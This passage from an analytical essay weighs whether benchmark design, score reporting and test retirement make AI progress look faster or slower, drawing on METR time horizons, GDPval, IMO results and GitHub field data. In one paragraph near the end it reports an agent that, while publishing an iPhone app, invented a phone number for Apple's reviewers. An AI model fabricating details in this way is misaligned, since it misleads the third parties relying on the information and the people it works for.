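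Selection also returns when developers choose which exams to publicize, even though the people who wrote the exams did not design them around AI. OpenAI highlighted a bar exam when it launched GPT-4 in 2023 and AIME in 2024, and in 2025 several companies publicized the even harder International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Developers moved to harder exams as the easier ones stopped impressing people. After a perfect score in 2025, scores on AIME could not improve further, and the results table OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra has no row for AIME or the IMO.

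At the IMO, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each, so somebody has to grade the work:

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | The contest's own coordinators |
| 2025 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 35 | Three former medalists chosen by OpenAI |
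| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the public models tested | 13 | Judges for MathArena, an academic project |

The 2024 score was one point short of a gold medal, and the two scores of 35 exactly reached the gold threshold for 2025. The seven-point gain understates the change. In 2024, people translated the problems into a formal language for the systems, which then took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think worked from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

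The 2025 results also depend heavily on who enters. Gemini Deep Think beat the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by 22 points on the same problems. A company whose system had scored 20 could have chosen not to report it, and nobody knows how many did. MathArena avoids this problem by running public models on new contests and publishing all the scores. The contest results, like the benchmark indices, show rapid progress from 2024 onwards, but they cover too few years and too narrow a range of ability to check the rate.

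### Task length in human time

METR's time horizons cover a much wider range. METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where it has no human attempts, and then measures how often a model succeeds at each task. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

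Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With k at 0.8, a number chosen for illustration, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Success with a 4-hour horizon | Success with an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 64% |
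| 16 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 64 hours | 10% | 16% |

A task's place on this scale depends on how long people take to do it, regardless of how models perform. METR can therefore add longer tasks as models improve without starting a new scale, and it can score old and new models on the same suite. It also runs the tests itself, so a developer can't simply leave out a bad result. The horizon doubled seven or eight times in 35 months, from a few minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

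But METR still has to choose which four-hour tasks to include. It needs tasks that software can score and that a model can do from written instructions, which leaves out most work that depends on colleagues, clients or taste. This could affect the trend as well as the level. Training also needs a score, so developers can train models more easily on tasks that software can score, and models may be improving faster on those tasks than on work that only a person can judge.

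The suite also has only 5 tasks, out of 228, that take people 16 hours or longer. If a model would solve such tasks half the time, and each counts as one result, there is a 3 in 8 chance that it will solve at most one of the five or at least four. With k at 0.8, success rates of 20% and 80% on tasks of the same length imply horizons five doublings apart, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's fit uses the shorter tasks too, but they add little information once a model solves nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of the suite, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon extends up to 60 hours. Scoring rules also matter more in this range, as the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

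Longer tasks would help, but two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and probably cost more than $1 million.

Ho and colleagues provide the best comparison between time horizons and a benchmark index. The line they fitted between the two is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes and C the capability estimated from benchmarks. A doubling of the horizon is then worth ln 2/3.69, or 0.19 units. By that conversion, the index's pace before and after the 2024 speed-up corresponds to a doubling every 6.4 months and then every 3.3 months, close to METR's own seven and four.

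This match is partly due to Ho and colleagues fitting the line to METR's data. But the size of the speed-up does not depend on the line, and it was similar on both measures, at about 1.95 times on the index and 1.75 times in METR's data.

The high correlation between the two measures (an R² of 0.85) is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise steadily with release date will correlate, whether or not they measure the same thing. A stricter test would be whether models ahead of the trend on one measure are also ahead on the other. However, single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. That is surprising for a coding test, but the samples were small.

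### Work samples from 44 occupations

A test designer can start from the work that people are paid to do, rather than from tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that the work is mostly digital. GPT-4o labeled every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

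This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and some take weeks. At least three people reviewed each task. Quality control included a model-based screen, which is different from keeping only the tasks that models fail.

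For the published results, other professionals compared unlabeled work by models and by people on 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took over an hour. Three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at a task. Blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's.

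Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time. Their win rates can be set beside the capability that Ho and colleagues estimated from other benchmarks, using the high reasoning setting where a model has one:

| Model | Release | GDPval win rate | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | 1.77 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% | 2.47 |
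| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | 2.65 |

The models rank in the same order on both measures. About 86% of the gain on GDPval came between GPT-4o and o3, compared with 84% of the gain in estimated capability. Four models from one developer are limited evidence, but scores on GDPval, a test drawn from wage statistics, did rise in much the same pattern as an index made from tests that people had largely designed to be hard for AI.

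The agreement may not have lasted. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from about 39% for GPT-5 four months earlier. Going by the relationship in the table, that is a gain of almost 0.8 units, or well over a year of frontier progress. The gain may be real, since OpenAI was working hard on spreadsheets and presentations, where GPT-5 had lost many comparisons. But OpenAI had also published the test and knew what its graders liked, and a work sample is no longer a clean control once developers optimize for it. In the original study, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its formatting, together with minor changes to the harness, raised its win rate by about five points.

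Later comparisons are harder because OpenAI's table for Astra has no GDPval row. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in mid-2026 with 1,890 points, but its rating scale doesn't convert into a win rate against professionals.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job hard, including manual work, proprietary software, communication with other people and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The instructions supply all the context, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length. These omissions probably make models look more capable than they are, but their effect on the trend over time is less clear.

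Even by these figures, the practical gain was small in 2025. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals, but the estimated speedup fell to 1.12 times when a professional had to check the model's work and redo the task if it wasn't good enough. For GPT-4o the ratio was 0.87, so using it would have taken longer than having the professional do the task alone.

### Patches that pass the tests, judged by maintainers

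Human judges can also replace the scoring software on an existing benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports such an experiment with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of its open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They decided whether they would accept each patch without being told who or what had written it.

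Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic scoring (standard error 2.7). Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

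The trend is less certain. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had set a record at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and it reversed in one of the three projects. METR calls this weak evidence of slower progress.

The evidence about the speed of improvement is weaker still because a lower score tends to rise by fewer points anyway. In the sample, the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 32% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainers had accepted exactly half of the passing patches each time, the share of all patches they accepted would have risen from 16% to 33%, which is 17 points instead of 34. The study is good evidence that automatic scoring overstated how useful the patches were, but it doesn't show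 that the benchmark exaggerated the speed of improvement.

This control replaces only the marking, and the tasks are still those the benchmark's designers chose. The models had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments the way a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

### Code written and software released

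Field studies drop the test altogether and look at what people produce with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not, using the second developer's activity from a year earlier, before such tools could have affected it as much. The combined effect of all three generations shrank at each step from writing code to releasing it:

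| What developers produced | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong that limit is. If code and human review carry equal weight at one step, and only the amount of code changes, then

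output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Code and output both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The study also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on three of them and barely risen on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

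No benchmark designer or AI developer chose what these programmers worked on, so the selection effects in test design and score reporting don't apply, but other selection effects do. Programmers decide for themselves whether to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as a busy period begins. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking that adopters and controls had followed similar paths beforehand, and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, which showed very small effects. The main data cover only public projects. Because the study compares each programmer's output with their own earlier output, it can't count anyone who had never released anything before adopting AI. If the tools helped many people publish their first program, the 30% figure is too low.

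Other field evidence is mixed. In early 2025, a randomized trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools, while other studies of coding agents have found gains of 35% to 40%. METR has since found its trial method less reliable and has been considering surveys and observational data instead.

The trend is in the same direction as in the benchmark indices. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10% among people who adopted it in 2022, compared with 180% and 30% for all the tools available in 2025. Within a generation of tools, the effects also followed the timing of major model launches. But these figures can't confirm or refute a rate of 0.55 units a year, because when human review limits output, a large gain in capability and a large gain in test scores that doesn't carry over to real work both produce a small gain in releases.

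## Whether selection makes progress look faster or slower than it is

AI tools increased the amount of code that programmers wrote far more than the number of programs they released. That suggests benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving. Many arguments about AI progress confuse how useful AI is with how fast it is improving.

### Level, rate and acceleration

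Selection can distort the level of ability at a given date, the rate at which ability rises, or acceleration, which is a change in that rate. Suppose that the best model's true capability starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.5 units a year, and that a chart adds some bias to each measurement:

| Bias in the chart | Start | After one year | After two years | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
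| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grows by 0.1 a year | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, but only from the second year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A constant bias makes every model look better than it is but leaves the rate correct. A bias that grows steadily makes progress look 20% too fast, and one that appears partway through makes steady progress look like a speed-up of 40%. In general,

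measured rate = true rate + yearly change in the bias

A bias with an upper limit therefore distorts the trend less over longer periods. The gap between the tests that developers report and the ones they don't is 0.12 units. A bias of that size would add 0.24 units a year to a six-month trend if it built up over those six months, but only 0.04 units a year to a three-year trend if it built up over the three years.

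According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are probably too long, because the people METR timed knew less about each task's background than professionals doing similar work. If every estimate were twice the true figure, every model's time horizon would also be twice its true length, but the time it takes horizons to double would not change.

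METR's estimate of the rate of AI progress rose in January 2026, when it switched to a new set of tasks and new testing software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means 5.6 doublings over two years instead of 4.4. This was mainly because the estimates for older models went down, so the trend line started lower and rose more steeply. The two versions didn't cover exactly the same models, but the comparison shows that the choice of tasks can change the measured rate by about a quarter.

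### The case that charts overstate progress

The argument that charts make progress look too fast has three premises:

1. Benchmarks favor tasks that software can score easily.
2. Developers train their models on tasks like those in the benchmarks they report.
3. Developers publish flattering results more often than disappointing ones.

If all three are true, the charts mostly show the skills on which models have improved most, and the results that came out best.

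Benchmarks favor tasks that software can score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic check. Much real work has neither, so models look better on benchmarks than they would in an ordinary job. METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

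This gap makes the measured rate of progress too high only if it is widening, and METR found only weak evidence that it was. The evidence looks stronger in METR's unadjusted figures, where maintainers' acceptance rates rose 15.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 4.6). But maintainers also rejected some human-written patches, so the unadjusted acceptance rate had less room to rise.

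Other evidence on the gap is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI agents have improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy. But in its article on reasoning benchmarks, Epoch AI judges that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind text-only reasoning but is still improving rapidly. So a skill that benchmarks have neglected can be far behind and still improve quickly.

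The claim about training is harder to answer. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and therefore works best on tasks that software can check. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, is also a platform for this kind of training. Even if a benchmark's test questions stay secret, a model may have been trained on very similar ones.

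Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave a partial reply on the group's podcast. He expects a model that does well on GPQA Diamond to do well on other self-contained graduate-level science questions, unless the developer has cheated. Coding agents also seem useful on many tasks that don't resemble benchmark tasks. He allows that this may be because developers train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. But the user gets a more capable model either way, so training toward benchmarks makes a chart misleading only when the training is narrower than the ability the chart is supposed to measure.

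Burnham says that models have made "halting progress" on Epoch AI's chess puzzles, which developers probably care less about than mathematics. That fits the idea that models improve more slowly at skills nobody trains them for, but one game is weak evidence.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was central to the first reasoning models. If it raised benchmark scores more than it raised other abilities, it would have introduced a new bias into the charts at about the time that progress seemed to speed up, as in the last row of the table above. METR's time horizons could share the bias, because software also scores most of METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues dated the speed-up in their index to several months before the first reasoning model, which is evidence against this explanation, but their method dates changes too roughly to settle the question.

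Selective publication of flattering results is the weakest reason to think that selection distorts the apparent rate of progress. Baack and colleagues call the benchmarks in release announcements "flexible narrative devices" that serve marketing more than science, which is a fair warning for anyone comparing two rival models. But even if developers had gone from publishing their best 20 results out of 30 to publishing only their best eight, the earlier worked example implies a change equal to only about two weeks of frontier progress. Independent testers also fill in some of the results that developers leave out.

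Together, the premises make a good case that benchmark scores overstate everyday usefulness. Of the three, only training could plausibly make progress look much faster than it is over several years.

### The case that charts understate progress

The opposite argument has four premises:

1. People drop a benchmark when models approach its ceiling, before further gains can show.
2. Wrong answer keys keep the highest possible score below 100%.
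3. New benchmarks leave out what models can already do.
4. Weak harnesses and small budgets hide some of what models can do.

A chart that stops tracking a test once scores reach 90% can miss substantial progress. On a test with a slope of 4, a rise from 90% to 99% equals 0.6 units of capability, or more than a year of frontier progress. The same gain usually shows up on a harder test, and an index that links the two tests loses little if enough models have been scored on both.

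The loss is greater when no harder test exists. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos could complete software tasks of up to about 16 hours half the time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to measure it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress if the model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. A stricter threshold would keep the suite useful for longer, but readers who follow the 50% line would still see it flatten, or become very uncertain, for reasons unrelated to the models.

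Wrong answer keys are common. A review described in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) found that between 2% of questions (on the mathematics part of MMLU) and 42% (on GSM8K) were invalid. Their effect grows as models improve. Suppose that 15% of a test's questions have wrong keys and no model gets credit for them:

| Model | Score on a sound test | Score on the faulty test | Capability lost on the chart |
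|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | 42.5% | 0.08 units |
| Later model | 95% | 80.8% | 0.38 units |

The later model's true lead over the early one is 0.74 units, but the faulty test shows only 0.43, so progress looks about 40% slower than it was. Epoch AI's index corrects for known errors but not for undiscovered ones.

The example assumes that models never pass a faulty question, but they sometimes do. Such faults may also be rare outside the hardest tasks. METR asked maintainers to review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found far more faults, but it covered only tasks that its own model often failed. Wrong answer keys therefore probably distort scores mainly late in a benchmark's life, when few other questions remain unsolved.

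Leaving out skills that models have already mastered distorts measured progress less than it might seem to, because models can't improve much at those skills. The exception is a skill that models master while designers are still writing the test, as happened with much of MirrorCode, Epoch AI's program-rebuilding benchmark. Burnham advises designers to publish a small sample of hard tasks first and to consider another project if models solve them. This would save designers a lot of work, but if they all did it without reporting the samples that models solved, the record would omit some of the areas where models had improved fastest. Burnham thinks a benchmark is worth publishing even if models saturate it on release day, because it shows how far they have come. No count exists of the tests that designers abandoned because models could already solve them.

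Looking for weak spots can also make strong models seem worse than they are. Burnham reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets his favorite GSM8K question wrong, but the question is something of a trick, and people get it wrong too. He suspects such mistakes matter little in practice, because a model working on a longer task would be more likely to notice them.

Harnesses and budgets can also make AI agents look less capable than they are. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where to find the correct login details, invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and needed a person to step in once. An automatic test that allowed no help might well have recorded a failure, although the agent did nearly all of the work.

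The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent most of the rest checking the app's status. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of 100 such projects would cost $2 million per model, so ordinary benchmarks use shorter tasks and smaller budgets.

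A single success with human help shows what a model can do under good conditions, which may be very different from what it usually does. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments aren't standardized and are hard to repeat. Small budgets of tokens (words or pieces of words) make progress look slower than it is only if they hold newer models back more than older ones. That is plausible, since the best models can now keep working on a MirrorCode program through hundreds of millions of tokens. Tom Adamczewski, who works on the benchmark, guessed that with more tokens they could finish programs of about 100,000 lines, though he said he was very uncertain.

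The argument that selection understates progress is strongest for the newest models, which score close to the maximum on many tests and can use budgets that few testers can afford. It is much weaker for a trend that covers several years and many overlapping tests.

### What researchers disagree about

Most people who have argued about this in public disagree more about what a given score means than about the speed of progress.

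Kapoor and colleagues say that benchmarks "can both overestimate and underestimate progress". Their reasons mostly concern the level of ability rather than how fast it improves. Scores can be too high because benchmarks avoid messy situations, and too low, as when a website's test for human visitors stopped an agent that could otherwise have done the task. They recommend supplementing benchmarks with long, realistic experiments.

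Marcus thinks that the charts encourage exaggerated claims. He objects that METR's main graph covers only software tasks, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and not from bigger models. The difference between thresholds is large. In the simplified version of METR's curve, the longest task that a model completes with probability q takes a person

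t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/k)

where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 16 hours and k is 0.8, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 2.8 hours, and 95% only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

But if k stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 95% all double at the same speed. A reader who mistakes the 50% horizon for reliable performance will then be wrong about how long a task models can reliably complete, but right about how fast that length is growing. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some reason to think that recent models are more consistent than METR's main estimates imply. Most reasonable changes to the calculation lower recent models' 50% horizons, and many raise their 80% horizons. This supports Marcus's doubts about the headline number but weakens his point about reliability.

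Marcus accepts that AI is getting better at some things, and he cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which Mythos is not far off the trend in Epoch AI's capability index. His main objection about speed is that he expects future progress to meet limits, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until college. That may be right, but it doesn't show that charts exaggerate the progress already made. His claim about the present level is easier to test, because he predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that people who say AGI has arrived are confusing benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

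METR's researchers hold a narrower version of the same view. They warn against reading a SWE-bench Verified score as a measure of how useful coding agents are, but they don't claim that agents can't meet maintainers' standards.

Epoch AI's staff disagree about how much people should expect from benchmarks. Adamczewski sees a systematic gap between benchmarks and reality, in which designers try to capture some broad ability and models do very well on the test, but the practical effects fall short. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, which he thinks failed as an early sign of automation. Burnham replies that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, so a high score shows only that a model can do self-contained tasks. He compares them to fixing individual bugs, which AI now does well enough to have changed how programmers work without replacing them.

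Lizka objects to scores that lack natural units, and the objection applies most strongly to claims that progress is accelerating. Lizka generally expects bends in score curves to come from which tasks happened to be chosen.

### Forecasts that were too low

People who think charts understate progress often point out that forecasters keep underestimating scores. According to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026), leading forecasters predicted in early May 2026 that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year, and Claude Mythos reached it the same month. The article is AI-generated, so it deserves little weight alone, but better evidence shows the same pattern. For example, MirrorCode turned out easier for models than Adamczewski had intended. Ho and colleagues also found that extending the trend in their index from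 September 2024 would have given a slightly low forecast for the following year. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to arrive.

Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. Suppose that forecasters make ten predictions in January about the best scores in December, and that five will turn out too low and five too high. By June, models may already have passed three of the five low forecasts, but the high ones can't be proved wrong until December. Anyone who counts the settled forecasts in June will find three, all of them too low, although the full set of ten is unbiased. Forecasts should therefore be judged only after their deadline.

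Analysts also can't tell from a surprising score alone why it was surprising. Suppose forecasters expect next year's best model to score 50% on a test, and the model turns out to be 0.25 units more capable than expected. It will score 73% if the test's slope is 4 and 88% if the slope is 8. An analyst who saw only the 88% score and assumed a slope of 4 would think forecasters had underestimated the model by about 0.5 units, twice the actual error. Training aimed at the test would also raise the score. Forecasters therefore have to guess how hard developers will work on that benchmark, as well as how fast AI will improve in general.

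Many of the same people have also expected too much from a given score. Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored about 50%. METR and other experts were surprised in 2025 when AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They were surprised partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

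If benchmark scores overstate useful ability, we would expect predictions to be too low for scores and too high for practical effects. But we would expect the same if ability rose quickly and companies took years to use it. Burnham thinks the scores were broadly right, since investors have put enormous sums into AI and developers' revenue is growing. The forecasting record shows that people have often been slow to expect high scores, but it can't show whether those scores exaggerated the underlying improvement.

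### Direction and evidence for each effect

The entries under "rate" assume a chart covering several years. Faulty questions and weak harnesses can distort scores even without selection, but they are included because the case for understatement depends on them.

| What happens | Level of ability looks | Rate of progress looks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers aim new tests beyond current models | Too low at launch | About right if margins and slopes stay the same | Good on low launch scores, weak on how margins change |
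| Designers keep only questions that chosen models got wrong | Too low for those models | Too fast early in the test's life | Good on the mechanism, weak on its size |
| Newer tests have steeper slopes | Unclear | Too fast on charts of single tests | Weak (one rough estimate) |
| Designers abandon tests that models already pass | Too low | Too slow | Weak (remarks by designers) |
| People drop saturated tests | Too low for the best models | Too slow on single charts, about right in a linked index | Good that it happens, moderate on its effect |
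| People drop stalled tests | Too high | Too fast | Weak (few known cases) |
| Tests favor work that software can score | Too high | Possibly too fast | Good for level, weak for rate |
| Developers train toward the tests they report | Too high on skills outside the training | Possibly too fast, especially since 2024 | Weak (a gap of 0.12 units that could be chance) |
| Developers choose which results to announce | Slightly too high | About right | Good on what they announce, weak on what they withhold |
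| Developers publish the best of many versions | Slightly too high | About right unless the number of versions keeps growing | Good on the mechanism, moderate on its size |
| Researchers tune new methods more than old ones | Too low for old methods | Too fast | Good in several small fields before 2025, weak for large language models |
| Tests contain wrong answer keys | Too low, mostly near the ceiling | Too slow near the ceiling | Good that errors are common, moderate on their effect |
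| Testers use weak harnesses or small budgets | Too low | Too slow, with a jump when the harness improves | Good in single cases, but most mature harnesses differ little |
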